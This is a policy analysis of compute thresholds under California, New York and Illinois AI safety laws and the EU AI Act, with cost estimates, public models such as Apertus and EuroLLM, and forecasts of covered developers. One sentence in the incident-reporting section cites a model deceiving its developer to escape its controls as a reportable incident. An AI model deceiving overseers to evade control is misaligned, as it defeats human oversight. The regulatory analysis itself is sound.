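| Report published with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Same |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about its own safety framework |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | Same, plus an anonymous channel for reports |
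| Published safety framework | No | Yes (Illinois from 2028) |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York and Illinois |
| Annual independent audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | None specified | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, in New York and Illinois |

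The duties in the middle column are light. The report on a new model gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most developers already publish these facts in a model card, the short description that accompanies a release, and a model card counts as the report under all three laws.

Incident reports should be rare, because a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report if its model deceives it to escape its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A startup would have to report such deception to three states on two different deadlines.

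None of the three laws sets a fine for the startup if it fails to file, because their penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. The whistleblower rules have more force, since an employee in California can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

The heavier duties require permanent staff. A large developer must write and follow a framework that describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects unreleased weights. In Illinois it must also hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and let the auditor see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

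They also write that New York's law applies only to models with more than $100 million in compute costs. That condition was in the earlier text, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has no cost threshold and no longer includes an earlier rule on distillation. Removing that rule helps startups because distilling a larger model is one of the cheaper ways to get a capable small one.

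None of the laws applies to a startup merely because it builds on another developer's frontier model. New York's law, for example, does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Fine-tuning is less straightforward, because all three laws count both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's compute. Even so, a startup that slightly modifies an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations probably would not become a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, which suggests that only the startup's own computation counts. Illinois words its definition a little differently, but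 the natural reading is the same. If that reading is right, the American rule is far more lenient than the EU's one-third rule for a startup working on a small model.

### Universities

New York is the only one of the three states that exempts universities. The final RAISE text exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that California's law has no such exemption. The Illinois law has none either.

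If a New York university sold access to a frontier model, that business would probably not count as academic research, so the exemption would not cover it. A university in Boston could not use the exemption, even though the Act could apply to its models if they operated partly in New York.

The definition of a developer may also exempt state universities. The New York and Illinois laws require a developer to be a "person", which covers individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". This seems to include a private university such as Northwestern but not a public one such as the University of Illinois. SB 53 does not define "person", so it is less clear whether the law covers California's public universities.

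The revenue threshold was designed for companies and does little to help universities. Many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the laws count gross revenue, not just revenue from AI. A private university in California or Illinois that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would therefore probably have the same duties as Google, while a startup with the same model and $20 million in sales would have only the lighter duties. This difference will have no practical effect as long as universities train far below the compute threshold, but legislators could easily remove it by copying New York's exemption.

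The laws' definition of "deploy" already helps academics. A developer must publish its report when it deploys a model, but sharing the model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The Illinois General Assembly added research to these exempt purposes. A company can thus let a university study an unreleased model without first publishing a report on it.

### CalCompute

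To help small developers, SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others wider access to chips. The consortium would have 14 members, four of them from universities and national laboratories, and would try to place the cluster within the University of California. It would also have to estimate the cost, suggest sources of funding and propose how to choose which projects get computing time.

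As of December 2026, CalCompute is only a plan. The consortium must deliver its report by 1 January 2027 and will then dissolve. The law provided no money, and this part of it has no effect until the legislature appropriates some. That money would pay for a design, and lawmakers would have to vote separately to build anything. SB 1047 contained a similar plan with a deadline a year earlier.

A separate Illinois bill proposed a computing cluster called ILCompute, but the law that passed does not include it. The American laws spare small developers most duties but have not yet given them more compute.

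### Federal commitments since 2026

Federal policy has moved towards voluntary agreements with the largest companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes President Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

In September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with the president. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments place no duties on a university or startup that has not signed them, whatever the size of its models.

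### Which threshold protects startups more?

The compute threshold alone exempts nearly all startups from the three laws. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy the 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B for about six months at 40% utilisation. A startup that trains only smaller models has no duties under these laws, so removing the revenue threshold would not affect it.

If lawmakers instead removed the compute threshold and kept the revenue threshold, the startup would still be exempt from the safety framework and audit requirements. But the basic duties would then apply to every developer of a general model, including many university groups. The amendment that excluded models below 10^26 operations from SB 53 therefore helped most small developers more than the one that raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

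The revenue threshold matters to a much smaller group, startups with enough investment to train frontier models but few sales so far. Without it, these startups would have to publish a framework, produce regular risk summaries and, in Illinois, undergo an annual audit. A startup loses this protection if a large company takes control of it, because the parent's revenue then counts as well. A minority investment has that effect only if it brings control.

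This group will probably grow as computation gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have exempted a startup that spent $60 million to reach 10^26 operations, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The laws that replaced it have no such test, so the same startup would have to publish a report on its model and disclose serious incidents. It would be exempt from the other requirements because its revenue would fall below the laws' threshold.

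## How close do universities, open-source projects and startups come to the thresholds?

Renting enough chips to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000. Reaching its upper threshold of 10^25 costs about $20 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 costs about $200 million. Most academic groups have too few chips to reach even the lowest threshold in a reasonable time. A few publicly funded projects have gone well past it, though. Apertus, a Swiss model and the largest in the table below, used about three quarters of the compute needed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

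### What it costs to reach each threshold

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour (a round assumption, since rents vary with the supplier and the length of the contract), the bill is $14–21 million. The same sum for the other thresholds gives:

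| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2–3 an hour | Time on 8 chips | Time on 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, lower) | 69,000 | $140,000–210,000 | 1 year | 17 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, upper) | 6.9 million | $14–21 million | 99 years | 10 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP (US states) | 69 million | $140–210 million | 990 years | Almost 2 years |

These figures depend a lot on the assumed utilisation and hourly price. 10^25 FLOP costs about $9 million at 60% utilisation and $2 an hour, but about $42 million at 20% and $3.

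Newer chips reduce training time more than cost. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the same number format. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 3.1 million B200-hours, and eight of the chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over five months. The run is cheaper than on H100s only if a B200 rents for less than 2.25 times as much. At an assumed $4–6 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs $12–19 million, hardly less than on H100s.

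All of this covers a single run in which nothing goes wrong. Apertus is an example of a real run. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They used Nvidia GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU. With 4,096 chips working together, each processed 723 tokens a second, about a third of its peak speed.

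The main run used around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. Including these, the team thinks 90 days on 4,096 chips is realistic. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers average throughput to 21% of the chips' peak. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 13 million chip-hours and cost $26–39 million, nearly twice the textbook estimate.

Even this leaves out salaries, data preparation and the smaller experiments that come before a large run. But a university that wins time on a public supercomputer pays nothing to rent chips, so it is limited by the number of chip-hours it can get.

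### What academic groups have

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest recent evidence on academic computing. It covers 5,889 papers on large general models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and includes a survey of 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four chips, and most projects used between one and eight. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days.

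A group that ran four A100s, the most common chip in the study, for all 123 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10^21 operations, or 5% of the lower EU threshold of 10^23. Four H100s would reach 17%. The group would need about 24 H100s to reach the threshold in the same period.

Some groups have many more than four chips, and a few projects used so many that the study's mean was 46. The published counts are also incomplete and probably too low. Only about a sixth of the papers gave the number of chips. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of the authors had used more chips than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Even with twice the hardware, the typical group would still be well short of 10^23.

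Most of these researchers also don't train models from scratch. In the papers, 13% concerned initial training, 36% later adaptation and 49% how finished models run. The researchers most often used Meta's Llama models. A group that works with existing models rarely comes near the duties of a provider, whatever its budget, but it needs other developers to keep publishing weights.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers language research up to 2025. Among papers that gave a chip count, the share using one or two chips fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, and three to eight became more common. Only 11.7% used nine or more in 2025. For the other 88.3%, reaching 10^23 FLOP would have taken a year or longer, even on H100s. About half of the papers that year reported both the type and the number of chips, so the true share of large projects could be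 somewhat different.

Cloud computing does not fill the gap for most academics. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic could use about four chips at a time and 85% had no budget for renting more. It also cites a count in which industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024 and academia produced none. National facilities help some universities more than others. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities, known as R1, accounted for about 71% of the users of the national computing resources in the study and roughly three quarters of the computing time.

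Groups with access to a large machine can approach the lower threshold without building a chatbot. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a set of models that learn from images of human brain tissue. The training runs on JUPITER, a German supercomputer, used a total of 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. They took 316,000 chip-hours, almost five times what the 40% assumption predicts, so unusual academic work can need far more chip time per operation than language-model training. Such a model would fall outside the EU's general-purpose rules even if it crossed the threshold.

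A large institutional cluster makes much larger training runs possible. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly on national security, has one with 632 H100-class chips, according to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP in under five days and 10^25 in about fifteen months. But thousands of people use the laboratory's machines, and the largest run in the paper used 256 chips to train a model with only 350 million parameters.

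### The largest public models

The projects that cross 10^23 are mostly consortia or well-funded institutes. Schlag (2026), one of the leaders of Apertus, lists the main developers of "fully open" models, which are released with their data and training methods as well as their weights. Besides Apertus, the list includes Olmo, from the American non-profit Ai2; K2, from a university in Abu Dhabi; SEA-LION, from Singapore; and two European consortia, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM.

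| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Swiss public consortium | 70 billion | 17 trillion | About 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public consortium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.74 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 (non-profit) | 32 billion | Estimated from chip-hours instead | 1–2 × 10^24 | 10–20% |
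| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | Swiss public consortium | 8 billion | 19 trillion | About 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% |
| EuroLLM-22B | European consortium | 22 billion | 4 trillion | About 5.3 × 10^23 | 5% |

Only the figure for the first Apertus model comes from its developers. The estimate for Apertus 1.5 70B scales that figure by the number of training tokens, and the estimates for the 8-billion-parameter version and EuroLLM use the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token. For Olmo, a course page by tsamardzic gives 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. The range in the table assumes utilisation between 20% and 40%.

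A consortium used a public grant to develop EuroLLM. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the aim as an open model that handles all 24 official EU languages, and reports that the team trained it on 400 H100s at MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. At 40% utilisation, training would take about 38 days.

Every model in the table exceeds the lower EU threshold, by a factor of 5 to 76. A developer of a serious multilingual model will cross it almost automatically. TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that the language-technology company Tilde trained on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, would cross it after only 560 billion tokens. Only Apertus is within a factor of five of the upper EU threshold. The American threshold of 10^26 is more than ten times the training compute of any model in the table.

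### Apertus and the EU line

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and other institutions. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. The standard formula puts the larger model's training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team's estimate is 7% higher, probably because it includes the computation that relates tokens to one another.

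The team faced technical obstacles as well as financial ones. The centre's supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 GH200 chips, but it serves many sciences, and nobody had used it to train a language model of this size. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes months of repairs. A fault in the Linux kernel kept crashing machines during long jobs, so the engineers patched Nvidia's driver to get around it. Other scientists' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the team moved the training data to faster disks. A faulty compiler library made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start. Even after these problems were solved, each chip did only about 80% as much work at full scale as it did in a small group.

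A university with $20 million but no such engineers would probably not reach 10^25 FLOP, so counting only chip-hours understates the barrier.

The Apertus team designed for the AI Act from the beginning. Switzerland is not in the EU, but anyone in the EU can download the model. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement refers to the Act's transparency duties, and the team filled in the European Commission's form for training data and gave the date it placed the model on the EU market. It could have argued that a university publishing weights is outside the Act, but that argument would have been fairly weak because the team updates the model regularly and encourages companies and public bodies to use it.

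Copyright took the most work. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues excluded pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from collections made before the opt-out. These removals go back to collections from 2013, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). This is much stricter than respecting an opt-out only from the day a site posts it.

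Checking the opt-outs also caused problems. Coles and colleagues mention large-scale crawling from the centre, partly to fetch current robots.txt files. Internet providers raised the alarm because it looked so much like an attack on other networks. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, researchers in unrelated fields would have lost access to outside services.

The team also changed the training so that the model would memorize less text. When the software measures the model's errors, it skips an average of one token in 50, so the model never learns to predict those tokens and has trouble repeating a long passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times in training. The Act doesn't require this technique, but using it gives rights holders less reason to complain.

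The finished data summary for Apertus 1.5 is eight pages long. It names the main datasets and their licences and explains how the team filtered them. The Swiss National AI Institute did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it published its own account of how it meets the commitments. The form names no representative in the EU, and a provider of an open-source model doesn't need one. In March 2026, AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) evaluated the summary for the first version. In the category for the document itself, it gave the summary 87% for transparency and 84% for usefulness.

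Apertus has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users who download version 1.5 must also accept a separate use policy and share their contact details, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page. The model probably keeps its open-source exemption despite these conditions. If it lost the exemption, the team would have to provide technical documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. The team already publishes its code, data and methods, so preparing the documentation would mostly involve reorganising existing material.

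The upper threshold may become a more serious question. For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, the team started from the first model's weights and trained the larger version on another 2 trillion tokens, this time with images and audio as well as text. The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training, as quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), so the compute for version 1.5 is added to the original 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

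At the first version's rate of about 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the 10^25 threshold at around 22 trillion tokens. It has been trained on 17 trillion so far. Two more updates of the same size would leave it just below the threshold, and a third would take it over. The real margin is probably smaller, because version 1.5 handles much longer passages, which take more computation per token, and because later fine-tuning also counts.

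If that happens, a public research consortium will face the stricter tier's duties unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. It would have a good argument, since a model that reached 10^25 FLOP through a series of small updates in 2027 or later would be far behind the leading models, and Imanol Schlag told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

### How long would a public supercomputer need?

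JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, has around 24,000 GH200 chips and exceeds 40 exaFLOP/s (40 × 10^18 operations a second) in AI work, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). At that speed, it could in theory perform 10^25 operations in under three days.

Any real training run would be slower. The 40 exaFLOP/s figure is for FP8, a format that stores each number in only 8 bits, according to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. Developers more often train in 16-bit formats, which the chips process about half as fast, and training never reaches the chips' peak speed. With 24,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, JUPITER would need 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the pace of the Apertus run, including overheads, it would need about 23 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 4 to 7.5 months.

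A research group will hardly ever have the whole machine for that long. On a share of 4,096 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about ten weeks at 40% utilisation and four and a half months at the Apertus pace. The question for a public project is therefore how much time it can win, and European grants have become quite large:

| Project | Grant | Compute at 40% utilisation, if all of it went into one run |
|---|---|---|
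| EuroDistil-Compact (2026) | 80,000 node-hours, or about 320,000 H100-hours | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| EuroLLM's next models (from 2026) | 2 million chip-hours on JUPITER | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EuroLingua-GPT (2024) | 8.8 million H100-hours | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| OpenEuroLLM (2025) | Over 10 million chip-hours on four machines | At most about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

EuroHPC, the joint body that runs the EU's supercomputers, awarded these grants. EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil-Compact* page describes the smallest, which is for a model with only 3 billion parameters but includes enough computing time to cross the lower threshold four times. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* reports the next EuroLLM grant.

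The two largest grants would in theory reach 10^25 FLOP, but neither project planned to spend its whole grant on one model. The German science news service idw reported the award to EuroLingua-GPT, which planned several models over a year. OpenEuroLLM (2025) intended to spend part of its time on small models that inform the design of larger ones. Two of OpenEuroLLM's four machines, LUMI and Leonardo, also have older and slower chips than the H100, so its total in the table is too high. In March 2026 the project was planning an 8-billion-parameter model, followed by a bigger one, and OpenEuroLLM (2026) expected to need still more computing time. A grant of 10 million chip-hours therefore doesn't imply a model near the upper threshold.

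The next public model could come much closer to the thresholds. In June 2026 the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to Domyn (2026).

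On JUPITER alone, 2.5% would be about 600 chips, which could perform 7.6 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. The other machines would add to that, so the allocation is probably just enough to reach 10^25. Whether the model crosses that threshold depends on how many parameters it uses for each token. If it used all 400 billion, it would cross after 4.2 trillion tokens, which is very little training data for a modern model. But the European Commission invited designs that use only part of the network at a time. With 40 billion active parameters, the model could process 42 trillion tokens before crossing.

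The Commission may thus end up supervising, under its strictest rules, a model that it selected and supplied with computing time.

### Startups near the line

A well-funded startup can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At $14–21 million, such a run would have taken 6–9% of the $230 million that Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had raised by 2024. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken most of that money.

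Several young companies had reached or passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, puts the Chinese startup Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The American startup Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which is at the threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above that figure.

The most important European case is Mistral, a French startup. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, and it labels both figures low-precision. It estimated the figure for Mistral Large by dividing the known training cost by the price a French cloud company charged for chips, so a discount or slightly different utilisation could put the model on the other side of the European threshold. Mistral Large 2 is more likely to be above it. Both models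 are far below the American threshold of 10^26.

A model's release date also affects when it must comply with the Act. Mistral Large 2 was on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to make it comply. Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025 and had no grace period. It has 675 billion parameters, according to the European Open Source AI Index, but its tier depends on how many of them it uses for each token and how many tokens it was trained on. It would cross 10^25 after 17 trillion tokens if it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or after 42 trillion if it uses 40 billion.

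Mistral does not appear to have published an estimate of how much money or staff time the systemic-risk duties require. The duties are largely the same for Mistral as for Google, but Mistral has fewer employees and less revenue, so testing, security and incident reporting could take up a larger share of its resources.

Most startups have much less to spend. Germany's Next Frontier AI competition, aimed at teams of three to five people, initially gives ten teams €3 million each, according to Cyber Valley's *Call for applications*. A team that spent all of this on H100s at €2–3 an hour could perform between 1.4 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well into the EU's lower tier, but at most about a fifth of the compute needed to reach the upper one. The organisers hope that the best teams will eventually attract up to €1 billion each, which would pay for several runs of 10^26 FLOP.

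## How many developers do the thresholds cover, and will that number grow?

By mid-2025, twelve developers had trained a model that Epoch AI estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. Perhaps a hundred had passed 10^23, and only two had passed 10^26 by Epoch AI's public estimates. All three numbers will grow, because the largest companies keep training bigger models and computation gets cheaper each year. Falling prices matter more to small developers, but the effect is slow. If chips keep improving at their past rate, 10^25 FLOP will still cost about $5 million in 2031.

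### From models to developers

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To find them, it checked recent releases from companies with large clusters, the top scorers on public tests of ability, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. OpenAI made eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and Zhipu made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each. The list includes startups with far less money than Google, but no universities or public consortia.

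Many of these developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some models from their test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only nine of the 33 models have its "high-precision" label, and eight have no figure. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it.

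The number of developers under the EU's stricter rules may differ somewhat from twelve, because both Inflection models are exactly at the 10^25 threshold, not above it, and some of the Chinese models may not be on the EU market. Still, twelve is more than lawmakers seem to have had in mind. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies".

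| Threshold | Models Epoch AI has identified | When | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 | May 2025 | Perhaps 100 or more (rough guess) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | Mid-2025 | 12 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 2025–2026 | 2 |

The lower EU threshold covers many more models. It is roughly the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models confirmed to be above the threshold and 86 more that might be. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324, about double the earlier count even if all 86 are included. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes over half of the known models to the United States and a quarter to China. The EU had 45 and the United Kingdom 41.

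Epoch AI doesn't give the number of developers at this level. If each had made as many models as the average developer above 10^25, the 324 models would come from about 120 developers. The true number could be higher or lower, since a university may train only one such model while a large company releases a family of them in several sizes.

In 2024, developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If they merely kept up that pace, there would be about 70 such models by December 2026. The number of developers has probably grown more slowly than the number of models, because much of the increase comes from the same few companies replacing their own models.

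### Epoch AI's projection for 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass the American threshold, which had only just become relevant at the time. The forecast starts from the largest training run of each year. The size of that run depends on how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the training lasts.

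A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips costs $2.4–4.8 billion at Epoch AI's price of $24,000–48,000 per chip, which includes servers and networking. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the first model Epoch AI found above 10^26. Spending on the largest run has grown about threefold a year. Because chips are also improving and runs are getting slightly longer, Epoch AI expects the compute of the largest run to grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030.

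Epoch AI next estimates how much compute the other models will use relative to the largest. Since 2010, a few models each year have come close to the largest run, and many have used a small fraction of its compute. Epoch AI adjusts this historical distribution to match the number of models it expects to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. It then draws a random value from the adjusted distribution for each model it expects developers to publish that year, and counts how many models exceed the threshold.

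It did this for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The totals include only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or have many users or citations, and all versions built on one training run count as a single model. The results also depend heavily on the historical pattern used, and choosing one unusual year's pattern over another's can double the count. An early version of the median scenario needed more electricity than seemed available, so Epoch AI lowered its assumption about spending.

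In the median scenario, 10^26 operations is an average amount of training compute for a notable model by 2030. The American laws would then cover many developers well behind the leaders, although the revenue threshold would still spare smaller ones most of the compliance work. Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work. If the ratio of models to developers stayed at its mid-2025 level, 30 models would come from about eleven developers.

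### Has the projection come true?

It is hard to tell how many developers the thresholds cover or whether that number will grow. The median scenario projected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's public pages list three: Grok-3, its successor Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is labelled "speculative". In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown as projected since Grok-3, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2026.

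Either growth slowed sharply or the leading companies trained larger models without revealing their size. Secrecy is probably the main reason, because Epoch AI noticed in 2025 that the leading developers were publishing fewer details, and it still estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The count of three is therefore a minimum. The projection of 30 could be roughly right, but outsiders cannot confirm it. The European Commission is better placed to check, because providers must notify it of their systemic-risk models.

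Forecasts for the EU threshold are even less certain. In the JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to predict the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Together, their intervals for the three dates span 25 to 2,007 models.

The lower end was out of date almost at once, since Epoch AI had already found 33 models by mid-2025. The upper end looks implausible because it would require six times as many models above 10^25 as Epoch AI had found above 10^23 in May 2025, although training a model at the higher level takes a hundred times the compute. A total between 50 and 200 seems more likely, but that range is still too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing.

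### Why a fixed line reaches poorer developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that a model of a given quality costs less to train each year, so more developers can train one. An image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the developers who spend the most stay ahead.

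In their account, large investors reach a new ability first. Companies with moderate budgets can train a model with the same ability some years later, and academics and small projects later still. By then the large investors usually have better models.

The AI Act's standard of "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, but its compute threshold stays fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations. As prices fall, more developers can afford a training run of that size, and the law presumes that their models match the most advanced ones, though most do not. A university that trained such a model in 2035 might be ten years behind the frontier and would still have to notify the Commission and argue that the presumption should not apply.

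However, Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to lose their advantage gradually if extra compute eventually stops making models more useful. A cheaply trained model could then match the best, and the presumption would be correct.

How soon small developers reach the line depends on the price of computation. Epoch AI projects that the speed a dollar buys in AI chips will grow 1.3-fold a year, and mentions an earlier estimate of 1.4. The higher figure amounts to a doubling about every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues also cite. If the cost of a run falls at the same pace, the time it takes to drop from today's price of roughly $20 million is:

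years = ln(20 ÷ target price in $ millions) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

| Cost of 10^25 FLOP | If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year | If it grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Early 2031 | Early 2032 |
| $3 million | Mid-2032 | Early 2034 |
| $1 million | Late 2035 | Spring 2038 |

If the starting figure is $14 million, the bottom of the current range, every date is a little over a year earlier. The amount in the middle row is roughly the initial grant in Germany's Next Frontier AI competition, so if the systemic-risk threshold doesn't change, a very small team with such a grant could cross it within six to eight years.

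The dates could be too late, because the law counts operations the same way in every number format and training in the faster 8-bit format is cheaper. At the same utilisation, a startup using that format would pay about $10 million today and $5 million around 2029. The dates could also be too early, because cloud companies do not have to pass on the savings from better chips.

The 10^23 threshold is fixed too, and it is much closer to the amount of compute most academics use. A group with four H100s now uses about 17% of that amount in a typical project. By spending the same money on newer chips, it could reach the threshold between 2032 and the end of 2033. Groups that train small language models from scratch would then have to consider copyright policies and data summaries.

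### Raising the line

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on what it is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU wants to find the models that first reach new abilities or all models with a certain level of ability. They favour the first aim, so they recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office has limited staff to assess them.

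According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain found the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

France and Germany have a different motive. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that they want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI's list suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, Aramco and Huawei, which all have models between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also give Apertus, the Swiss public model, room for many more updates.

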